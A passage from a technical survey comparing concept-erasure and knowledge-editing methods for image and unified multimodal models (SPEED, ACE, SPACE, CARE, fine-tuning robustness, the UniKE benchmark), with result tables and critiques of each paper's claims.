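where C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ, as before. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 entries, so preserving 768 linearly independent concepts leaves no direction in which to edit. AlphaEdit's relaxed null space avoids this, but edits in the extra directions slightly change the concepts that P should protect. In Li and colleagues' example images, lengthening the list made the plain null-space edit preserve the listed concepts less well.

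They therefore refine the list. They start with the update that would erase the targets without protecting anything:

Δ₀ = R Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + I)⁻¹

This is TIME's formula with λ = 1. For each concept c on the list, they compute ‖Δ₀c‖², which measures how much this update would disturb c, and keep only the concepts with above-average values. They drop the rest because the edit would affect them little.

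SPEED then adds slight variations of the remaining concepts. Random noise could produce text vectors that don't correspond to any sensible image, so Li and colleagues restrict the noise to directions that W maps close to zero, so that the varied vectors produce almost the same outputs as the originals.

Finally, SPEED requires exactly zero change for the marker at the start of every prompt and for the empty prompt, both of which are the same whatever the user asks for. The generator uses the empty prompt at every denoising step to compare its predictions with and without the text.

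The next table shows what each refinement adds when SPEED erases Van Gogh's style. FID here compares images from before and after the edit and is averaged over four other painters, so lower is better. The UCE average is calculated from the paper's separate figures.

| Edit | CLIP score for Van Gogh | FID for other painters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.75 | – |
| UCE | 28.10 | 44.5 |
| Plain null-space edit | 27.20 | 50.4 |
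| With the two exact constraints | 27.20 | 48.2 |
| With the shorter list as well | 26.68 | 38.0 |
| With variations as well (SPEED) | 26.29 | 29.4 |

The plain version of AlphaEdit's method changed the other painters' styles more than UCE did, partly because UCE's edit was so weak that it hardly removed Van Gogh's style. Still, the projector evidently didn't transfer to image models without changes. Shortening the list helped most, which supports Li and colleagues' explanation that a long list leaves too little room for the edit.

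### A hundred celebrities

Li and colleagues also erased up to 100 celebrities at once and tested the edited models on 100 others. The table gives the rates, in per cent, at which a face-recognition program identified the people in the images. FID again compares the edited model with the original, here on everyday captions.

| Celebrities erased | Method | Erased: recognised | Others: recognised | FID | Seconds |
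| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | UCE | 0.2 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 1.5 |
| | MACE | 1.6 | 87.7 | 37.3 | 207 |
| | SPEED | 1.8 | 89.1 | 30.0 | 3.8 |
| 50 | UCE | 0.0 | 31.9 | 209.9 | 1.8 |
| | MACE | 3.4 | 84.3 | 45.3 | 936 |
| | SPEED | 3.5 | 88.5 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
| 100 | UCE | 0.0 | 20.9 | 185.5 | 2.1 |
| | MACE | 4.8 | 80.2 | 50.4 | 1,736 |
| | SPEED | 5.9 | 85.5 | 45.0 | 5.0 |

The program recognised 89.7% of the other celebrities in the original model's images, so SPEED loses about four percentage points after 100 erasures. SPEED preserves the other celebrities somewhat better than MACE and is about 350 times as fast, but it erases slightly less completely.

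UCE did far worse in Li and colleagues' test than in its original one. Its CLIP score on everyday captions fell by about half after erasing 50 celebrities (26.5 to 13.5), whereas Gandikota and colleagues saw a drop of only 4% after erasing 100 artists. Li and colleagues were testing UCE as a rival method and may not have used its best settings. Celebrities may also be harder to erase separately than artists, because their names all lead the model to draw a person.

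Li and colleagues applied SPEED to Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 as well, but show only example images.

### Crossed projections in ACE

*ACE* uses the same kind of projector on the text side, then adds a projection after the matrices W_k and W_v because cross-attention recombines what the two matrices have separated. Even if the edit removes most of an unwanted concept from both matrices, the remainder can mix with ordinary content through the image features and affect the picture.

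The method therefore also changes the targets of the edit. Let K\* hold the text vectors of the harmless replacements. Let P_k be the projection that removes the directions used by the preserved concepts' attention keys, and P_v the corresponding projection for their attention values. For W_k, ACE minimises

‖(W_k + ΔP)K − P_v W_k K\*‖²

and for W_v,

‖(W_v + ΔP)K − P_k W_v K\*‖²

The projections are crossed, meaning that the target for the attention keys avoids the directions of the preserved values, and the target for the values avoids the directions of the preserved keys. The aim is to keep any trace of an erased concept in one matrix from interacting with ordinary content from the other.

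This reasoning is not entirely convincing. Attention compares keys with queries, never directly with values, so it is unclear why keys and values should be at right angles. The formula in the paper also contains the inverse of P, which doesn't exist when P removes any direction, so an implementation has to use a substitute. The main experiments test only the whole method, so they don't show how much the crossing contributes.

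After 1,000 erasures, ACE preserved images for everyday captions much better than UCE. FID in this test is measured against the ordinary reference set, so the unedited model also has a score.

| Method | CLIP score | FID | Share of test images with nudity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 31.4 | 14.4 | 14% |
| UCE | 22.1 | 69.2 | 2% |
| RECE | 22.1 | 70.4 | 1% |
| ACE | 29.2 | 47.4 | 2% |

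*ACE* describes the images after 1,000 erasures as indistinguishable from the original model's, but their FID is more than three times as high, which contradicts this. Judging by the CLIP score, the images still mostly match their captions.

Another test covered objects related to the erased ones, such as trucks after "driver" was erased. On average, a classifier recognised the related object in 88.2% of images from the original model, 53.0% after ACE and 3.5% after UCE. With ACE, recognition fell only from 82.4% to 80.4% for churches, but from 99.2% to 10.8% for horns.

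Speed claims are also hard to compare. *ACE* reports needing about 1% of UCE's time, but Li and colleagues timed UCE at 2.1 seconds for 100 celebrities, less than half the time SPEED took. A disagreement this large probably comes more from how each group ran UCE than from the formulas.

*Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (2026) states that existing methods can handle only a few hundred concepts, and presents a new one meant for thousands. The claims for ACE and EMCID, which each erased 1,000 concepts, are more optimistic, but ACE's FID suggests that a limit of a few hundred is fair for methods that edit cross-attention.

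### Sparse edits for larger models

In larger image models, closed-form edits may also be too weak. W_k and W_v contain 19 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in Stable Diffusion XL. According to *Empty SPACE*, UCE's formula spreads tiny changes over all these parameters, which is often not enough to remove a style.

SPACE, the method introduced there, adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight to UCE's objective:

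UCE's objective + λ Σ |w|

This penalty makes many weights exactly zero. It also rules out a solution in a single formula, so SPACE repeats two steps, usually 1,000 times. It moves the weights a little way in the direction that reduces UCE's objective, then shrinks each weight towards zero by a fixed amount α:

w → sign(w) · max(|w| − α, 0)

With α = 0.3, for example, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 and a weight of −0.1 becomes 0. Each step uses a simple formula and needs no backpropagation through the model, but the procedure as a whole is only loosely "closed-form".

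Between 80% and 90% of the cross-attention weights end up at zero, which in one test reduced the storage for the edited matrices from 630 to 188 megabytes. But because the penalty applies to the weights themselves, not to the changes in them, it can delete weights unrelated to the erased concept.

The results for erasing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL suggest this matters. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP assigned to the right style. SPACE's developers made all the measurements, including those for rival methods.

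| Method | Van Gogh (should fall) | Picasso | Monet | Warhol | Hokusai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| UCE | 86 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| SPEED | 92 | 100 | 94 | 96 | 100 |
| SPACE | 72 | 58 | 88 | 74 | 100 |

SPACE removes Van Gogh's style more often than UCE or SPEED does, but the same edit damages Picasso's style even more than Van Gogh's. When SPACE erased Van Gogh and Monet together, Picasso's style scored 92%, so the damage varies a lot between edits. UCE and SPEED preserve the other styles well, mainly because they leave Van Gogh's largely in place. SPEED's result is a useful check on the Stable Diffusion XL example images in its paper.

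### Removing only what sets a concept apart

Another way to limit damage is to remove only the part of a concept that other concepts don't share. CARE, a method from *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026), does this by correcting the attention values while the model generates an image, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

CARE builds on AdaVD, which records the attention value t of the unwanted concept and subtracts the component along t from the values of each prompt. The value for Snoopy, however, also contains features common to many cartoon characters, so removing all of it affects Mickey Mouse too. CARE collects the attention values of M concepts to preserve as the rows of a matrix B and replaces t with

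d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

This has the same form as C⁻¹k in ROME's update, and for the same reason: it gives less weight to directions that the preserved vectors use heavily. CARE then changes each value v to

v − δ (dᵀv / dᵀd) d

where δ is close to zero when v has little in common with t. A very large γ makes d parallel to t and turns CARE back into AdaVD.

Suppose the unwanted concept is t = (1, 1), the only preserved concept is (1, 0), γ is 0.5 and δ is 1. Then d is parallel to (1, 3). Subtracting along t would change the preserved value from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), while subtracting along d changes it to (0.9, −0.3). AdaVD changes the unwanted value to (0, 0), while CARE changes it to (0.6, −0.2) and so keeps much of the first coordinate, which the two concepts share.

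When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy, CARE did better than AdaVD at both removal and preservation. The table also includes SPEED's results on the same characters. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | CLIP score for Snoopy | FID for Mickey Mouse | FID for SpongeBob | FID for Pikachu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPEED | 23.5 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 16.8 |
| AdaVD | 20.3 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
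| CARE | 19.4 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 |

Upman and colleagues measured only the CARE row and copied AdaVD's from earlier results. SPEED's figures come from its own paper, which used fewer denoising steps. But Concept Ablation, a training method, scored similarly in both sets of experiments, so the difference in set-up is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Correcting the values during generation seems to disturb other characters much less than changing the weights.

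CARE was less successful at erasing several concepts at once. When it erased Mickey Mouse along with Snoopy, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD. The correction also has to run every time the model generates an image, whereas a weight edit is stored in the model.

### Fine-tuning after an edit

People often fine-tune an image model after someone else has edited it, for instance to teach it a particular style. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether UCE and ReFACT edits survive this in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*. They fine-tuned mainly on 1,220 captioned images in the style of the manga *Naruto*, and the images were unrelated to the edits.

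The study compared four kinds of fine-tuning. Full-size fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them, and DoRA is a variant that also rescales the weights. The study applied LoRA and DoRA only to the text encoder. The fourth method, DreamBooth, used pictures of particular objects and pets.

For UCE, the paper reports gender balance in images of six professions and people's judgments of images for 50 prompts likely to produce unsafe content. The first column below is calculated from the paper's figures, which seem to be the share of one gender, with 0.5 as an even balance. Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaced "blocked" images with a black square.

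| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average distance from an even gender balance | Unsafe images | Blocked images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.29 | 10 | 8 |
| Edited with UCE | 0.05 | 2 | 7 |
| Edited, then full-size fine-tuning | 0.13 | 8 | 0 |
| Edited, then DoRA | 0.10 | 5 | 0 |
| Edited, then LoRA | 0.14 | 11 | 4 |
| Edited, then DreamBooth | 0.10 | – | – |

He et al. conclude that edits generally don't persist, but in these figures the gender edit kept more than half of its effect under every kind of fine-tuning. With only 30 images per profession, a perfectly balanced model would land about 0.07 from an even split by chance, so some of the apparent loss may be noise.

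The safety edit seems to have weakened more, with unsafe images rising from 2 to between 5 and 11. But the filter blocked fewer images after fine-tuning, perhaps because it is less sensitive to drawings, so some of the additional unsafe images may be of a kind it blocked before. If unsafe and blocked images are counted together, only LoRA clearly weakened the edit, with a total of 15, compared with 9 for the edited model before fine-tuning, 8 after full-size fine-tuning and 5 after DoRA.

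The results for Flux don't have this problem, because the study recorded no blocked images. UCE reduced the number of unsafe images from 11 to 3, and fine-tuning raised it to 7, undoing half of the reduction. Of the 43 images that people had judged safe after the edit, 12 received a different label after fine-tuning.

ReFACT's edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4 still worked on 82% to 84% of prompts after LoRA fine-tuning and on 75% to 82% after DoRA fine-tuning, depending on the size of the added matrices. Arad and colleagues had measured 93% without fine-tuning. On Stable Diffusion XL, the edits worked on only 17% to 36% of prompts after LoRA and 22% to 49% after DoRA, but ReFACT had already worked less well on that model before fine-tuning.

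According to the study, DoRA removes edits most aggressively. This fits the ReFACT results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but LoRA did more damage to the safety edit and to ReFACT's edits on Stable Diffusion XL. The claim that UCE edits last longer than ReFACT edits is also doubtful, because the study never tested the two on the same task. UCE could have an advantage when only the text encoder is fine-tuned, since its edited matrices are in the denoiser, which doesn't change. Its edits can still weaken, because the retrained encoder produces different text vectors for those matrices from the ones used to compute the edit.

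He et al. recommend checking an edited model after fine-tuning and repeating the edit if necessary. Repeating the edit is quick with UCE, but the text vectors have to come from the fine-tuned encoder. Fine-tuning could also help remove a malicious edit, though the results suggest that much of it might remain.

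## Edits made in text, tested in images: the UniKE experiment

In a unified multimodal model, the language model that answers questions also prepares prompts for the image generator, so editing it might change the pictures as well as the answers. Gao and colleagues built the UniKE benchmark to test this. They edited only the language part of three such models, then asked the models for images.

### Prompts that leave out the answer

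UniKE contains 2,971 edits. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote the 964 attribute edits, which change an object's colour, material, shape, size or pattern, for example by making tomatoes blue. The other 2,007 are relation edits from CounterFact and MQuAKE. They change where something is, who made it, someone's occupation, or which organisation a person or thing belongs to. Gao and colleagues left out relations that a picture can't show, such as a person's native language.

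The image prompts mention neither the old answer nor the new one. A prompt for the tomato edit might ask for a close-up photo of a sliced tomato on a wooden cutting board. If the tomato comes out blue, the colour presumably came from the edited weights.

Attribute edits have up to four levels of difficulty. For an edit that gives peacocks a floral pattern, the first prompt asks for a peacock against a plain backdrop, and the second puts it in a tropical garden. The third describes a scene in which several things interact. The fourth asks for a scarf inspired by the peacock, which should inherit the pattern. Including those for relation edits, there are 5,535 tests.

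An edit succeeds in text if the first token of the new answer becomes the model's top prediction for the prompt used in the edit. For images, Qwen3-VL-235B, a language model that accepts pictures, judges whether the edit succeeded. It receives the image, a question about it and a requirement, such as that the banana be green, and returns yes or no.

### Few edits show up in the images

Gao and colleagues applied MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit to five MLP layers in each model. They also had the edited model write about the subject before drawing it. The table gives the results as percentages.

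| Model | Editor | Efficacy in text | Image accuracy, prompt alone | New fact stated in the writing | Image accuracy after writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovis-U1 | MEMIT | 59.8 | 8.7 | 43.6 | 24.4 |
| | PMET | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| | AlphaEdit | 64.7 | 7.4 | 44.5 | 20.7 |
| BLIP3o-4B | MEMIT | 68.9 | 15.2 | 45.5 | 16.3 |
| | PMET | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| | AlphaEdit, softened | 77.9 | 16.1 | 61.7 | 17.3 |
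| OmniGen2 | MEMIT | 58.3 | 8.7 | 44.6 | 12.2 |
| | PMET | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| | AlphaEdit, softened | 76.4 | 11.5 | 58.9 | 17.9 |

With the prompt alone, the best image accuracy is 18.5%, for PMET on BLIP3o-4B, where efficacy in text is 76.3%. The efficacy of about 92% in the paper's abstract is for AlphaEdit on OmniGen2 and covers only relation edits, for which image accuracy was about 13%.

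These scores also seem to leave out the harder attribute tests. The attribute percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 959, the number of tests at the first level, and the overall scores fit a total of 959 + 2,007 tests. Image accuracy was 35% to 40% lower at the later levels than at the first, even when the model wrote about the subject beforehand.

Comparing image accuracy with text efficacy overstates the gap, because an image prompt is always a new wording. Generalisation in text would be a fairer comparison. For attributes, text efficacy fell by about 70% between the first and second levels, although the prompt still named the object and the attribute. It averaged 47% at the first level across all nine combinations of model and editor, so a 70% fall would bring it to roughly 14% at the second. Image accuracy for attributes averaged 9% at the first level. Much of the gap may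 therefore come from the familiar problem of edits generalising poorly, rather than from anything specific to images.

### Writing the fact down first

In the version where the edited model writes first, it receives a general template for the category, retrieves its stored information about the subject and describes how the subject should look. For the peacock, Ovis-U1 described flowers, leaves and vines. The generator then receives this text along with the original image prompt.

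With PMET, this raised image accuracy from 9.7% to 28.3% in Ovis-U1, but only from 18.5% to 19.3% in BLIP3o-4B, where the gain came entirely from attributes and accuracy on relations fell slightly.

Writing had also helped language models use edited facts in MQuAKE. But here, once the text includes "floral", the generator only has to follow an ordinary description. The improvement shows that the language model can often recall the edited fact in a new context, but not that the weight change directly affects the image.

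After PMET edits, all three models produced the new fact in text in 52% to 54% of cases, but Ovis-U1 turned it into correct images far more often, so recall doesn't explain the difference between the models. Gao and colleagues point out that Ovis-U1 passes every text token to its generator, while BLIP3o-4B compresses the text into a fixed number of vectors. The compression may lose some of the added description.

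### Sizes and occupations transfer best

Gao and colleagues compared kinds of fact in the version with writing. Among attributes, size was the easiest and shape the hardest. Size prompts include a second object for comparison, which helps both the generator and the judge. Shape requires precise geometry, and models often got the new shape right in text but failed to draw it. Colour and material were in between, and patterns were difficult because they have to look consistent across a surface.

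Occupation was the easiest relation, since a uniform or a tool is enough to show it. Locations and affiliations were harder because they depend on details such as landmarks and logos. Creators were among the hardest, despite high efficacy in text, because a picture of an object rarely shows who made it.

Since the models had already written about the subject, these differences mainly reflect what a generator can draw and a judge can recognise. They don't show which facts would carry over best without that writing.

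### What the image generator receives

All three models use a diffusion transformer to draw the image, but they connect it to the language model differently. OmniGen2 passes on the language model's final hidden states for the prompt. BLIP3o-4B adds 64 trained query vectors to the end of the prompt and passes on only their hidden states. Ovis-U1 joins the hidden states from the last two layers into a vector of 4,096 numbers per token, which a fixed matrix reduces to 1,536.

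Gao and colleagues propose that an edit can change the next word without changing these vectors enough, or in the right way, to change the picture. The tomato edit only has to make "blue" the most probable word after "The color of the tomato is". An image prompt doesn't mention colour, so if late attention retrieves whichever property the prompt mentions, as Meng and colleagues suggested for GPT, the image prompt may never trigger this retrieval. ReFACT avoids this problem because its search doesn't target the next word.

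To measure the change, Gao and colleagues took 100 PMET edits and averaged the vectors that the generator received for each prompt. They then compared the averages before and after the edit:

shift = 1 − cos(angle between the two averages)

A shift of 0 means the same direction, and 1 means a right angle.

| Model | Shift, prompt alone | Shift after writing | Image accuracy, prompt alone | Image accuracy after writing |
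| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovis-U1 | 0.018 | 0.154 | 9.7% | 28.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B | 0.031 | 0.064 | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 11.4% | 16.0% |

In Ovis-U1, the edit alone turns the average vector by about 11 degrees, and the edit plus the writing turns it by about 32 degrees. This is the largest increase, and Ovis-U1 also gains the most in image accuracy. But after writing, OmniGen2 has a larger shift and lower accuracy than BLIP3o-4B, so the size of the shift can't fully explain the accuracy.

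The measurements don't show whether a shift goes in the right direction, such as whether the edit moves the vectors for "a tomato" towards those for "a blue tomato". The larger shifts after writing are also hard to interpret, because adding any text to a prompt changes its average vector. A useful control would be to measure the shift when the unedited model writes about the same subject.

### Does Ovis-U1's projection weaken the edit?

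Gao and colleagues argue that the fixed matrix in Ovis-U1 filters out much of the edit. The matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 1,536, so it must discard some directions in its input. They calculated that the directions that the matrix can pass on contain 31.9% of the edit's squared length for MEMIT, 34.2% for AlphaEdit and 34.8% for PMET. These shares are slightly below the average for a random vector, which is 1,536 / 4,096 = 37.5%.

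However, losing two thirds of the edit matters only if the projection shrinks the rest of the prompt's signal less, which they didn't measure. Their other figures suggest that it may shrink both about equally. Before the projection, the change from PMET edits was 0.078 times the size of the original vectors. At the generator's input, the ratio was 0.077, but this was measured separately, apparently with AlphaEdit, so the inference holds only if the two editors are comparable here.

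The change in Ovis-U1 is also small before it reaches the projection. The same ratio for PMET was 0.262 in OmniGen2 and 0.527 in BLIP3o-4B. The projection may weaken the edit further, but something earlier in Ovis-U1 must account for most of the difference.

The image generator itself doesn't seem to weaken the edit. Gao and colleagues followed the change through Ovis-U1's diffusion transformer at one denoising step, and its size stayed within about 2% of its initial value.

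### Softening AlphaEdit's projector

AlphaEdit restricts changes to directions that the preserved keys barely use. In BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2, the same layers process text and prepare the conditioning for images, so Gao and colleagues expected their keys to occupy more directions and leave too little room for an edit. SPEED ran into a similar problem in cross-attention when its list of preserved concepts grew. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced AlphaEdit's projector P with

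P̃ = αP + (1 − α)I

with α = 0.7 for BLIP3o-4B and 0.6 for OmniGen2. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary AlphaEdit, and setting it to 0 removes the projector. With α = 0.7, a vector in a direction that P would remove keeps 30% of its length. A vector in a free direction doesn't change.

The softened projector protects old knowledge less than the 30% suggests. Take the first edit to a matrix with a single entry, where the key is k and the projector multiplies it by p. AlphaEdit's formula, with its constant μ, closes the fraction

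p k² / (p k² + μ)

of the gap between the current output and the target. Suppose k² is ten times μ. In a protected direction, ordinary AlphaEdit has p = 0 and makes no change. With p = 0.3, the edit closes 75% of the gap, compared with 91% when there is no protection at all.

Gao and colleagues also limited each update to at most 0.5 times the size of the weight matrix in BLIP3o-4B and 0.4 times in OmniGen2, which are generous limits. They chose the settings to balance efficacy in text with stable image generation. Their explanation is plausible, but they give no scores for the unsoftened version on these two models, so it is unclear how much the softening helped.

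### Missing baselines and the judge

The experiment has no scores for unedited models, either with or without the new fact in the prompt. Orgad and colleagues reported both baselines for TIME, so readers could see how much of the possible improvement an edit achieved. Some of the 9.7% for Ovis-U1 may have nothing to do with the edit. An unedited model will rarely draw a blue tomato, but it could draw the new occupation by chance when prompted for a person at work. Some of the failures may also be things the model can't draw at all.

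Gao and colleagues didn't check their judge against people either. Related models have done fairly well elsewhere. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.76 between Qwen3-VL and human raters on counterfactual images, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human raters reached 0.85 with each other. In *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.81. *VIF-Bench* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter version agreed well with people overall, but was more lenient than other judges about whether images followed visual instructions.

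Even slight leniency in the judge matters when correct images are rare. If 5% of images showed the new fact and the judge wrongly accepted 5% of the others, the measured accuracy would be 9.75%, almost twice the true figure. The real gap would then be even larger than the measured one.

Sequential editing could have the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues made their edits one after another in the same model, so earlier edits may have faded and accumulated damage may have spoiled some images. The experiment has no single edits for comparison, so it can't distinguish these effects from a failure to transfer.

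The benchmark doesn't measure specificity in text or images, so it is unknown whether an edit to tomatoes also changes apples, or whether images for unrelated prompts get worse. The damage could be considerable where both the language model and the image generator depend on the edited layers.

### The gap without closed-form edits

Two fine-tuning experiments make it less likely that MEMIT-style editing causes the gap. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained the language side of several models on profiles of invented people, such as Kaelorix, who likes strawberries. They then asked for images such as "Kaelorix's favorite fruit", or for a portrait of the person who matched a description. To reduce bias, they scored each image by first converting it to a written description and then comparing only that description with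 the right answer.

BLIP3o scored highest with the prompt alone, at only 16%. BAGEL, another unified model, scored 6% with the prompt alone and 44% when it reasoned in words first. Kaelorix had no favourite fruit before the training, so these failures can't come from an old visual association overriding the new fact. Strong visual associations, such as tomatoes being red, may still add to the problem in UniKE.

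Niu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why BLIP3o-4B did best in UniKE with the prompt alone and gained so little from written reasoning. Its query vectors may retrieve facts in much the same way as that reasoning does. When the researchers decoded the vectors' hidden states, words for the person's other attributes became prominent in the middle queries, and words for the fruit in the last ones.

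In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used about 100 facts to train models to confuse similar objects, such as a microwave oven and a rice cooker. When they trained BAGEL and OmniGen2 to give the wrong name for a pictured object, the models' answers changed, but their drawings hardly did. When they trained Show-o to draw the wrong object, its drawings changed, but its answers hardly did. Unlike UniKE, this test edits the link between a name and an appearance, but it shows a similar separation between answers and drawings without thousands of edits.

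New facts can also fail to transfer from images to text. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) teaches models new facts only through training on images, then tests them with questions in text. Some of the knowledge carries over, and models often find it easier to answer questions about facts they draw correctly. Training that links images and text for some of the subjects also improves answers about the others, so models can learn to share more knowledge between the two.
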